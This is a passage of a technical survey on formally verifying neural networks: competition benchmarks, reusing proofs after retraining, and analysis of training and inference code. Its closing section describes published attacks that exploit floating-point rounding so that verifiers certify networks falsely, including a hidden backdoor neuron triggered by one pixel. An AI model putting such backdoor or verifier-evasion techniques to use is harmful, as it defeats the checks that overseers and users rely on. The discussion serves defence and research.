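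Dalrymple and colleagues answered several of these objections in advance. A world model can include its own uncertainty, for instance by allowing a person to behave in any of a whole set of ways. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps still holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

As with the taxiway scenarios, the guarantee weakens with every step, so a guarantee over many steps needs an extremely reliable model. Someone also has to justify the value of ε.

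They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, in a model that people can check. Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That is a fair reason to write the model down, but it does not make the model accurate.

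The proposal is most convincing where the specification is partial. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. People can write a list of forbidden sequences, unlike a definition of "safe for humans". They also note that a safety requirement for a whole car can be easier to formalise than one for its object detector, though a proof about the car would still need some contract for the detector.

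The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple led at first. Its original 2024 plan included training specialised AI to do the modelling and proving. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled that part because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

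Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million for that work into tools for formal modelling and proof. The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where the critics largely agree with the approach. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

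Ammann expects AI to take over much of the work of finding proofs, which would leave people to check the specifications and assumptions behind them. The programme therefore also funds tools that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how groups can agree on the risks a specification should allow.

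## How did ease of checking shape which properties are studied?

Researchers tend to study properties that their tools can express and decide. For neural networks, these are mostly linear conditions on inputs and outputs, over small regions, on small networks. Published proofs roughly fit this pattern, but they would also fit it if researchers could not write better specifications. The verifier competition helps distinguish these explanations because the people who propose its benchmarks describe what they chose and changed.

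### A census of the 2026 benchmarks

The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in its regular track and six more in an extended track, with 3,618 queries in total. The table groups all 30 benchmarks by their proposers' descriptions of the property. The query counts and sizes come from Ladner and colleagues.

| What the queries ask | Benchmarks | Queries | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class after a small change to the pixels | 7 | 903 | 784 to 150,528 | 68,000 to 138 million |
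| Same answer after another kind of small change | 4 | 1,324 | 30 to 8,112 | 4,000 to 7.4 million |
| A requirement from the application | 6 | 592 | 1 to 800 | 4,000 to 68 million |
| Invariance or stability of a controlled system | 2 | 92 | 2 to 6 | 275 to 4,000 |
| Synthetic tests of the verifiers | 4 | 312 | 2 to about 12,000 | 100 to 67 million |
| No published description | 7 | 395 | – | – |

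(The parameter counts leave out an object detector and six networks from certified training.)

The first two rows are forms of local robustness and contain 11 of the 23 described benchmarks and 69% of the described queries. Almost half of these robustness queries come from one benchmark, safeNLP, and without it the share falls to 54%. Some placements are debatable. For example, a Collins Aerospace benchmark for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts mixes robustness with monotonicity and if-then rules, and is listed in the table as a requirement from the application.

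The claim about small networks is the weakest. The image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it, though some allow only one pixel to change. The claim about small regions is better supported. In the benchmark of small transformers, each pixel may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The benchmarks that cover a large part of the input space, such as ACAS Xu and the controllers, mostly have six inputs or fewer. Verifiers can handle many inputs or a large region, but rarely both, and the benchmarks rarely combine the two.

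### What do program verifiers check?

SV-COMP, the yearly competition for software verifiers, also covers a narrow range of properties. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, list six for its 36,402 tasks in C:

- the program never calls a given function
- it uses memory safely
- it frees all its memory before it ends
- arithmetic on signed integers never overflows
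- no two threads conflict over the same data
- the program terminates

The 1,731 Java tasks use two more, which are that assertions hold and that no runtime exceptions occur.

Most of these properties apply to any program, just as local robustness applies to any classifier. But a memory error is a fault in almost any program, while a change in a classifier's output within a small box around an input may never matter.

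The first property on the list is also more flexible than it looks. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* gives the same specification for whole categories of programs:

```
CHECK( init(main()), LTL(G ! call(reach_error())) )
```

The SV-COMP unreachability property holds if the program, started at main, never calls the function reach_error. A programmer can make that call conditional on any test. In the division program, adding "if x ≠ r + y·q then reach_error()" at the end would turn part of the postcondition into a standard SV-COMP task.

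### Moving the property into the network

People who write benchmarks for networks use a similar trick. In one benchmark, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and the property is that its predictions violate the grid's physical constraints by no more than a tolerance. These constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB cannot express. The benchmark therefore adds layers to the network that compute the violation, so the query only compares the result with a number.

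In a benchmark on aircraft taxiing, the property compares the controller's output with a linear function of the input, so the proposers added a connection that carries the input through to the output.

The format therefore allowed these properties, but the difficult part had to be encoded in the network. A verifier for the power-grid benchmark, for example, must bound sines and cosines. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 queries, while CORA, Bright, ACT and nnenum did not enter that benchmark.

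The grammar that Daggitt gives for VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users multiply variables together but still has no trigonometric functions. Four of the 2026 benchmarks exist only in the new version. All four are in the extended track, and at most five tools settled any of their queries. In two of the four, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, all 50 queries had counterexamples. It is too early to tell whether the new format will lead to many proofs of richer properties.

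### Who chooses the benchmarks, and how?

A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. Kaulen and colleagues report that nine benchmarks were left in the extended track in 2025, including those on the power grid, object detection and controller stability. Seven of the nine, including these three, moved to the regular track in 2026, so the vote now excludes fewer benchmarks than it did in 2025.

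What people choose to propose probably matters more. Members of competing teams proposed 13 of the 23 described benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of those. This need not be self-serving, since few other people have a reason to prepare a benchmark. But people who build verifiers know roughly what verifiers can do, and they tend to look for problems near the limit of those abilities.

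Several proposers also filtered the queries by difficulty. For each network in the certified-training benchmark, the proposer took two queries that α,β-CROWN settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that it did not finish. For the power-grid benchmark, the proposers adjusted the allowed change in load and the tolerance according to whether a standard attack easily found a counterexample, whereas a grid operator would set the tolerance by what the equipment can withstand.

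Filtering a benchmark can also hide verifiers' mistakes. For the transformer benchmark, the proposers removed images on which an attack had succeeded and images that a basic form of CROWN could already prove. In 2026, ACT reported proving all 200 remaining queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Its transformer result may be correct, but the benchmark has no known counterexamples to check it against, and the proposers acknowledge that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

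Proposers also changed the networks. The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network at its core. A database index that originally used a tree of networks became one larger network, because verifiers could not handle the step that chooses which network in the tree to use. The index comes from NN4SysBench, a suite that covers six uses of networks inside computer systems, three of which are in the competition. The uses left out include internet congestion control, where a natural requirement is that the sender eventually speeds up after conditions improve. This takes several steps and does not fit a single query about one output.

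These choices are better evidence than the census because they show that people adjusted thresholds, queries and networks to suit the tools. A lack of good specifications would not explain those adjustments.

### safeNLP: what exactly is verified?

The safeNLP benchmark starts from two practical concerns: a chatbot should admit that it is not human when asked, and it should not give harmful medical advice. In both cases, the system must first recognise the relevant kind of question, however the user phrases it.

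The proposers turned this into queries as follows:

1. Take a sentence that the system should recognise, such as a question about whether it is a robot.
2. Produce variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding, using a language model called Sentence-BERT.
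4. Draw the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.
5. Ask whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

The verifier checks only the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters. It does not check Sentence-BERT, which is far larger and does most of the language processing.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The counterexamples outnumber the proofs even though the proposers had trained the classifiers against attacks inside such boxes.

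The embedding gap makes it hard to tell what a counterexample or a proof means for a user. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and a counterexample can lie near any of them, even one that corresponds to no sentence. A proof covers only the box, and a new rephrasing may fall outside it.

Casadio and colleagues, who developed the method, acknowledge this gap between sentences and embeddings in *NLP Verification* (2024). They argue that no embedding can be perfect, because no program can reliably compute whether two sentences mean the same thing. They therefore propose measuring the gap, for instance by how well the verified regions generalise to new sentences, and report a method that reduces its effect in practice.

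One proposal is to use verified classifiers as filters in front of larger language systems. Even then, the proof would cover only the filter's last stage, not the chatbot's reply.

### Does small-perturbation robustness match a real threat?

In *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that papers on defences against altered inputs have mostly considered "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. In many of these games, the attacker may only make changes to an image that are too small to notice. Gilmer and colleagues write that they could not find a compelling example in which an attacker needed to make such small changes (quoted in the post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks ?*). A real attacker could instead keep submitting unaltered images until the system makes a mistake.

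Gilmer and colleagues accept the study of hypothetical attacks, but they ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of where those rules would apply. They are criticising work on defences, but the criticism also applies to proofs of local robustness, which assume the same rules. Few of the pixel benchmarks in the census include such an example.

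Robustness can matter for reasons other than security. Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019) quotes the conclusion of Gilmer and colleagues that errors found by an optimising attacker are still errors and are worth removing if possible. The post *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* makes a similar distinction and adds that the media and policymakers often miss it.

Local robustness is not strictly necessary for correct behaviour in use, since a network could fail only on slightly altered images that no camera would record. It still looks necessary for stronger properties, because a classifier that changes its answer when pixels change by 1/255 seems unlikely to cope with rain on the lens.

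Local robustness is a very convenient shared test for verifiers because any classifier and any test image can form a query without an expert's help. But a verifier that does well on images may do poorly elsewhere. PyRAT and NNV proved 88 and 93 properties, respectively, of CIFAR-100 classifiers with over two million parameters. On the stability benchmark, whose network has 275 parameters, neither proved any of the 68 properties that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved.

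The strongest defence of the focus on robustness is that tools built for it can check other properties once someone changes the components around the network. One benchmark puts a generator in front of a digit classifier and varies how far the digit is slanted. Six tools settled all 72 of the benchmark's queries.

### How far do the other benchmarks depart from the usual form?

| Benchmark | What may vary | What must hold | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples |
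|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera motion (MetaRoom) | every pixel, within the range a tiny movement produces | same class | 93 of 100 | 6 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | every pixel, slightly | at least one box still detects the object | 66 of 72 | 0 |
| Power grid | the electrical load, slightly | physical constraints, within a tolerance | 62 of 69 | 6 |
| Stability (LSNC) | the state, within a ring around the target | the system is stable | 68 of 80 | 12 |
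| Invariance (CERSYVE) | the state, anywhere in a bounded space | the system stays safe | 6 of 12 | 6 |

MetaRoom departs least from standard robustness checking. Its camera movements can be as small as 0.00001 metres, about a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper. It also replaces each movement with the lowest and highest values each pixel takes during it, so a movement in one direction becomes a box in 5,376 dimensions and the verifier receives an ordinary robustness query.

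The object-detector and power-grid properties still cover a small region around a known input, but they constrain the output differently. The detector produces 21,125 numbers that describe possible objects and their positions, and a counterexample must make every correct detection fail at once. The power-grid property is based on physics rather than the network's earlier output, although its proposers note that their changes in load do not exactly follow physical laws.

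Only the two control benchmarks go beyond small neighbourhoods. Both are tiny, and one of them, the stability benchmark, was still simplified to suit the tools. It replaces the equations of a quadrotor's flight with a small ReLU network that approximates them, which removes the trigonometric functions. A proof therefore applies to the approximate quadrotor, and someone would still have to bound the difference from the real one.

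Research outside the competition is broader. Ladner and colleagues cite 2026 work by NeuralSAT's developers on "structural robustness". The latest version of NNV handles video, graph neural networks and fairness, and can analyse changes to a network's weights instead of its inputs.

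## Does a proof survive retraining?

A verifier's proof applies to one fixed set of weights, but developers often change the weights. They retrain a network on new data, fine-tune it to correct mistakes, round its weights to fewer digits (quantization), or delete weights that matter little (pruning). The old proof then applies only to the previous version of the network.

Programs change often too, and regression verification keeps the work manageable by re-proving only what an edit affects. If an edited function still meets its contract, the proofs about its callers still hold. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) report in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that such methods have scaled program verification to industrial use, partly because most edits are local.

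One step of gradient descent changes nearly every weight a little, so no layer behaves exactly as it did before. A contract around the whole network still helps, since developers who retrain the controller of the car in the crosswind have to recheck only the controller's contract. Reusing a proof inside the network has to rely on something other than exact layer behaviour. Fine-tuning and quantization keep the same neurons and connections, whereas an edit to a program can change its control flow.

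### How much change a margin absorbs

Linear bounds prove that the small network's output is at most 1, so the property "output at most 1.5" holds with a margin of 0.5. Suppose retraining changes only the two output weights, which are both 1, by d₁ and d₂. Each hidden value is between 0 and 1, so the output can rise by at most |d₁| + |d₂|. If this sum is less than 0.5, the property still holds and nobody has to run a verifier.

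| New output weights | Largest possible rise | New bound | True maximum | Does the old proof settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | yes |
| 1.3 and 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | no, though the property holds |
| 1.6 and 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | no, and the property fails |

The hidden values never add up to more than 1, so the output rises by at most 0.4, the larger of the two changes. This tighter limit settles the second row. Tight bounds therefore make a proof last longer, because they leave a margin that the interval bound of 2 does not.

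Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues prove a general version for proofs that split into cases. Let m be the smallest margin across the cases, and let H be the greatest length (the square root of the sum of squares) that the last hidden layer's values can have. The old cases still prove a property of a single output if the change in the last layer's weights has a length of at most m/H. The theorem does not cover changes to earlier layers, whose effects pass through further ReLUs.

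### Conditions between the layers

For changes throughout the network, a proof can reuse conditions on the hidden values. Suppose the old proof recorded h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.2 for the small network, and retraining produces

1.2·ReLU(1.1x) + 1.1·ReLU(−1.05x)

Two separate checks are enough to show that the property holds. First, the new hidden values add up to at most 1.1, so they still satisfy the recorded condition. Second, any hidden values that satisfy this condition give an output of at most 1.2 · 1.2 = 1.44, which satisfies the property.

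The recorded condition needs slack on both sides. If the old proof had recorded the exact limit, 1, the first check would have failed. If it had recorded 1.5, the most the old output weights allowed, the second check would have failed, because 1.2 · 1.5 = 1.8.

In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) apply this method to deeper networks. They keep the old bounds for every layer and check that each retrained layer still maps its old input bounds into its old output bounds. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. If one layer fails, the verifier can widen that layer's output bounds and carry them forward through later layers until they fit inside the old bounds again.

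They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that uses a camera to follow a track. After each of four rounds of fine-tuning, verification took between 4% and 38% of the original time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The fine-tuning left the convolutional layers unchanged, and the proofs covered only the layers after them.

Cheng and Yan also use slack when the weights stay the same but the set of inputs grows. In one example, the output changes at most 100 times as much as the input, and every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, so every new output is within 2 of an old one. If the old proof showed that outputs were between 1 and 8, the new outputs are between −1 and 10, which is still within the required range of −10 to 10.

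### Templates for many queries

A recorded condition saves more work when it can be reused for many queries. For example, if an attacker may repaint any 2 × 2 patch of a handwritten digit, each of the patch's 729 possible positions is a separate query. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) handle such queries with a tool called FANC. It computes templates, which are boxes of values at a middle layer that the remaining layers provably map to the right class. If a query's bounds at that layer fit inside a template, the verifier can stop there.

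When a network changes, FANC first widens each template to include the values the new network computes for the original image. It then checks that the new network's later layers still give the right class for the whole template. If a query fits no valid template, the verifier continues to the output as usual, so FANC proves at least as much as the verifier it is built on.

On quantized networks, the median speedup was 1.55 times and the largest 4.1 times, excluding the time to create the templates. Including that time, verifying an original network and one quantized version together was at best 2.35 times as fast, and in one case slightly slower. On one pruned digit classifier, the speedup stayed near 2.8 times until 60% of the weights were removed. It fell to 1.09 times at 70%, and at 80% FANC was slower than verifying from scratch.

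FANC gives no overall speedup for the most common robustness property, in which every pixel may change slightly. That property involves too few queries per image for the templates to save more time than they take.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines when templates help even if the network does not change. In a seven-layer network with templates after the second layer, the verifier can skip the remaining five layers for any query that fits a template. If 80% of the queries fit, this saves 57% of the work. If 10% fit, it saves 7%, and creating and checking the templates can take more work than that.

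With the layers fixed in advance, as in earlier work, results ranged from 14% slower to 1.9 times as fast. Templates generally worked better on networks with certified training. A template that covers many queries must treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any of them, and too many unstable neurons make the template too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore try 200 sample queries first, then choose the layers or decide not to use templates. On average, this was 1.13 times as fast as fixing the layers.

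### Starting from the old cases

A complete verifier's proof is a tree of case splits. Every ReLU is either active or inactive whatever the weights are, so the old cases still cover every input to the new network. Only the bounds need recalculating. IVAN, a tool by Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, starts from the final cases of the old tree and splits further only where the new bounds are too loose.

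The old proof for the small network split the inputs at zero. For the retrained network, the output is at most 1.32 when x is positive and at most 1.155 when x is negative, so the same two cases prove the property without a search.

Reusing the tree unchanged saves less than half the work if the new network needs the same cases. In the example from Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, the tree has four splits and five final cases. Starting from scratch takes nine bound calculations, and starting from the final cases takes five. IVAN reduces this to three by removing splits that barely improved the old bounds. It also favours splitting neurons whose splits worked well before.

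On quantized image classifiers, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a verifier that started afresh, and on ACAS Xu it was 3.8 times as fast. In the best case, it reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 76 seconds to less than two. Coarser rounding reduced the speedup, which on one digit classifier fell from 4.4 times with 16-bit weights to 2.0 times with 8-bit weights.

IVAN depends on the two networks behaving alike. When Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was faster than the baseline verifier on all five image networks. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of them, because the old splits no longer suited the new network. The baseline for the image networks solves linear programs, so these figures don't show how much α,β-CROWN would gain.

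### Which learned conflicts still hold?

Clause learning records conflicts, which are combinations of phases that rule out a counterexample. Unlike a list of cases, a conflict can become false when the weights change. For the small network, a solver derives that no counterexample to "output at most 1.5" has the first neuron active. If retraining raises that neuron's output weight to 1.6, x = 1 is a counterexample with only that neuron active. A verifier that reused the conflict without checking it would miss this counterexample and report a false proof.

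*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) therefore checks each old conflict on the compressed network. Most conflicts survived quantization, with at least 95% still holding in 94% of the ACAS Xu results. Fewer survived pruning. When 20% of the connections in small digit classifiers were removed, at least 80% of the conflicts still held in fewer than half of the results, and no more than 20% held in about a sixth. The average speedups were 14.1 times for quantization and 9.2 times for pruning, but the baseline was a basic solver that Li and Li wrote themselves and describe as slow.

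Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that a conflict can be reused on the same network without a check if the new query's inputs and forbidden outputs both lie within the old ones. A conflict learned for inputs between −1 and 1 therefore holds for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, but might not hold between −2 and 2. The theorem does not cover networks whose weights have changed.

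They added this to Marabou and tried it on three tasks that ask many related questions about one network:

- **Finding the largest robust distance around an image.** The search tries different distances, and each query inherits conflicts only from larger ones. Average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, a speedup of 1.35 times.
- **Splitting the inputs.** When a query times out, Marabou halves its input region, and both halves inherit the conflicts. On 491 queries about learned Lyapunov functions for spacecraft docking, this was 1.92 times as fast.
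- **Explaining a classification.** The final sets of pixels that guarantee the answer were hardly smaller (844 pixels on average instead of 849), but the tool reduced them sooner.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also speeds up explanations of an unchanged network, but it reuses the final cases of earlier searches, as IVAN does.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

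Differential verification bounds the difference between two networks' outputs on the same input. As with other relational properties, analysing each network separately gives loose bounds. For the small network and its retrained version, interval analysis gives output ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.475, which only show that the difference lies between −2 and 2.475.

*ReluDiff* (2020) instead pairs each neuron with its counterpart and bounds the difference layer by layer. In the example, retraining raises the first hidden value by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 0.05. Including the new output weights, the output rises by at most

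(1.2 · 0.1 + 0.2) + (1.1 · 0.05 + 0.1) = 0.475

This is less than the old margin of 0.5, so the property still holds after both layers change. Most of the relaxation error affects both networks equally and is left out of the calculation. *NeuroDiff* (2020), a successor to *ReluDiff*, tightens the bounds further. In one of its examples, analyzing the networks separately bounds the difference between −21.83 and 21.12, while *ReluDiff* bounds it between −3.11 and 2.56.

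Bounding the difference between the old and new networks is easier than verifying the new one when the change is small and the old proof left a wide margin. One bound can then extend every old proof about the same inputs to the new network. Such a bound is also useful when the only specification for a compressed network is that it should agree with the original. But a network that agrees closely with the original also keeps the original's mistakes. If developers retrain a network to change its behaviour, the difference will be large where they succeed, so they have to verify the new network directly on those inputs.

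### Fine-tuning with a guarantee

Training can also take the old proof into account. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) uses bounds from DeepPoly to attach a certificate to a network for each verified property. Later training penalizes weight changes larger than the certificates allow. The penalty only discourages such changes, so a guarantee still requires a check of the finished weights.

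None of these tools gives a formal guarantee for a fine-tuned large language model. The experiments with FANC and IVAN used only networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons.

Low-rank updates, a common way to fine-tune large models, leave a weight matrix W as it is and add the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, an update of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The product can still change every entry of W, so training fewer numbers does not necessarily make a proof easier to reuse. A differential verifier might be able to exploit the update's simple structure, but a bound on the difference between the two models is useful only alongside a proof about the original, and current verifiers cannot produce one for a model of that size.

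## What can be proved about the code around the model?

The proofs described so far are about a mathematical function with fixed weights. Training code prepares the data and produces those weights, and inference code runs the trained network on a real machine. People write both programs, so ordinary program analysis applies to them. An error in either program can make a proof about the network irrelevant.

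| Object | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Training code | a subtraction that compares every prediction with every target |
| Network | an output above its limit for some allowed input |
| Inference code | an exponential too large for the machine to store |

### Errors in training code

Training code works on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A tensor's shape lists the size of each dimension, so a matrix with three rows and two columns has shape [3, 2]. Most of this code is in Python, which does not check shapes before the program runs.

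*Static Analysis of Shape in TensorFlow Programs* (Lagouvardos, Dolby and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which three predictions have shape [3, 1] and three targets have shape [3]. Subtracting one from the other should give three errors, but TensorFlow, a machine learning library from Google, expands both tensors to shape [3, 3] and returns nine differences, one for every pairing of a prediction with a target.

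The program doesn't crash, but it trains the wrong model. Suppose the targets are 1, 2 and 3. Perfect predictions should have a mean squared error of 0, but the program computes 12/9, about 1.33. If the model predicts 2 every time, the program computes only about 0.67. Training therefore pushes every prediction towards the average target.

Pythia, a tool by Lagouvardos and colleagues, finds such errors without running the program. It collects the shapes in the program text and follows them through each library call, using rules such as "[i, j] times [j, k] gives [i, k]". It can also warn about code that runs only by coincidence. For example, one program declares images of 784 pixels (28 × 28) but reshapes them to 24 × 24, or 576 pixels. It would crash with 35 images, but with 36 it runs, because 36 · 784 = 49 · 576, and turns the 36 images into 49 scrambled ones.

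Pythia found 11 of 14 shape errors that an earlier survey had collected from questions on Stack Overflow, and 11 of its 13 reports were correct. Two of the three errors it missed depend on information that is not in the program text. Since Pythia can miss errors, it is not a sound verifier. ShapeFlow, by Verma and Su (2020), instead runs the program on a version of TensorFlow that works with shapes. This avoids some limits of static analysis, but a run covers only the path the program takes.

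Interval analysis can find numerical faults in the same code. A classifier's training loss is commonly −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. Softmax never makes p zero in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating point e⁻¹⁰⁴ rounds to zero. If the correct class scores 104 below the highest, p is therefore 0 and the loss is infinite. An analyser that computes only that p lies between 0 and 1 will warn about the logarithm. If the programmer replaces p with max(p, 10⁻¹⁰), the interval starts at 10⁻¹⁰ and the warning disappears.

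Data leakage is an information-flow error in which test data influence training. Suppose the training values are 1, 2 and 3, the test value is 10, and the program subtracts the mean from all the data before it separates the two sets. The mean is then 4 instead of 2, so the training data depend on the test value, and the test result may overstate how well the model performs. An analyser can mark everything computed from test data and warn if a marked value reaches the training step. This is harder in notebooks because people can run the blocks of code in any order, so the analyser has to consider many possible orders.

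### What does a proof about training code show?

A stronger goal is to prove that training code correctly implements its mathematics. Suppose the small network's output is w₁·ReLU(x) + w₂·ReLU(−x), where w₁ and w₂ are its output weights. The derivative with respect to w₁ is ReLU(x). If a programmer writes x instead, the code will pass every test with a positive input, but at x = −1 it returns −1 where the derivative is 0. An attempt to prove that the code computes the derivative would fail because of this error.

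Proofs can also cover the whole training process for simple models. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a proof in the theorem prover Rocq that training converges for a single-layer perceptron, which labels an input x as +1 or −1 using only the sign of a weighted sum w·x. Training starts with w = 0 and adds the correct label times x to w whenever an example x is misclassified.

Suppose some direction u of length 1 separates the classes, so that the label times u·x is at least γ for every example, and no example is longer than R. The standard argument has three steps:

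1. Each correction raises u·w by at least γ, so after k corrections u·w is at least kγ.
2. Each correction raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the example was misclassified. After k corrections, w is at most R√k long.
3. Since u·w can't exceed the length of w, kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, training makes at most 100 corrections. As in the total correctness proof for the division program, a limit on the number of steps shows that the process ends.

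Correct training code guarantees only that the model fits the data in the way the mathematics describes, so the theorem does not show that the classifier is any good. If someone swaps all the labels, the classes are still separable and the same proof applies, but training produces a classifier that is wrong on every example.

Cordeiro and colleagues also mention a formal guarantee in Rocq about how well a trained network will perform on new data. Such guarantees normally assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, which no analysis of the code can establish.

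### The implementation gap

Most verifiers treat a network's weights and values as real numbers, but computers store them in floating point, with a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give an example in 64-bit arithmetic:

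(10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰ = 0

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020 = 2020

Near 10²⁰, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 2020 to 10²⁰ rounds back to 10²⁰. With numbers of ordinary size, changing the order of addition makes only a tiny difference. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6.

Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified network and the running one the implementation gap. Verifiers usually read a network from a file in the ONNX format. Developers convert their networks to this format using largely manual, unverified procedures. The file also does not fix the order of additions. A graphics processor may split a sum between its cores, and the software that runs the network may merge layers or switch between convolution algorithms.

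Some important details appear only in the source code. Softmax computes eˢ for each score s and divides it by the sum of these exponentials. For scores of 100 and 99, both exponentials are too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". Careful programmers first subtract the largest score from every score, which doesn't change the exact answer. The code then returns about 0.73 and 0.27.

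Ordinary program analysis can check this code, but intervals are too imprecise. If both scores are between 0 and 100, intervals put a score minus the largest score between −100 and 100, which can't rule out an overflow. To rule it out, the analyser has to record that no score exceeds the largest one. Intervals failed on the small network for the same reason, because they don't record how values are related.

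Differences between platforms can be large. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated one training run on different platforms, and a 6% difference across a whole image-recognition pipeline. The 6% figure includes the effects of camera noise and image processing, so rounding does not explain all of it.

### Attacks on verified networks

A proof with a comfortable margin usually survives rounding. The small network even has no rounding error, because one of the two numbers it adds is always zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, therefore looked for inputs where the margin almost vanishes. They attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues:

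1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove local robustness around it.
2. Use the verifier to find the altered image that comes closest to changing the network's answer.
3. Change the pixels of that image at random by up to about 0.0000002, staying within the allowed distance, until a real implementation gives a different answer.

The experiment used 32 handwritten digits and 32 small photographs, with five convolution implementations included in PyTorch. The table shows how many times the results contradicted the verifier.

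| Implementation | Digits, out of 32 | Photographs, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd's method | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded. Winograd's method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and half of the attempts on it succeeded.

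These images are far from typical. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false guarantees for them. This suggests accepting a proof only if it leaves some margin.

Jia and Rinard warn that a margin does not protect against someone who designs the network. They built a network for which CROWN gives a false proof, because CROWN merges layers before calculating and the running network does not. The scores in this network differ by only about 10⁻⁷, but extra layers can multiply them by 10⁷, which makes the difference look normal.

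Zombori and colleagues also attacked MIPVerify through the design of the network. Their network contains the neuron

ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1)

where ω is a huge weight and B, which depends on the input, is between 0 and 1. When B is 1, the running network adds the 1 last and outputs 1. MIPVerify leaves the arithmetic to an optimiser, which may add in another order. If ω is above 2⁵³, then ω + 1 − ω comes out as 0 and the neuron seems never to activate. MIPVerify missed the network's real behaviour for all 8,500 combinations of settings they tried, with each of three optimisers.

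An attacker can avoid a suspicious-looking weight of 2⁵⁴ by spreading it over 20 layers with weights of about 6.5 each. Zombori and colleagues also used the neuron as a backdoor in a digit classifier. A slightly bright pixel in the top left corner, which is always black in the standard data, triggers whatever behaviour the attacker chooses, yet the network gets the same verification results as the original. Adding tiny random changes to the weights stops this attack, but Zombori and colleagues suspect that others are possible.

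A verifier that makes no mistakes in exact arithmetic can still miss an attack on the deployed network, because computers round numbers. Suppose a neuron computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is so large that the machine rounds ω + 1 to ω. The neuron outputs 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 on a machine that adds from left to right. An attacker could use it as a switch that changes the network's answers only on such machines. To rule this out, a verifier must allow for every order of operations that the deployed code might use.

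Some verifiers, including DeepPoly, already round their bounds outwards to allow for floating-point error. Jia and Rinard point out that these allowances assume a particular way of calculating, such as adding the products directly. Switching to Winograd's method or to less precise hardware can invalidate the guarantee, so they recommend specifying which implementations a verifier's proofs cover.

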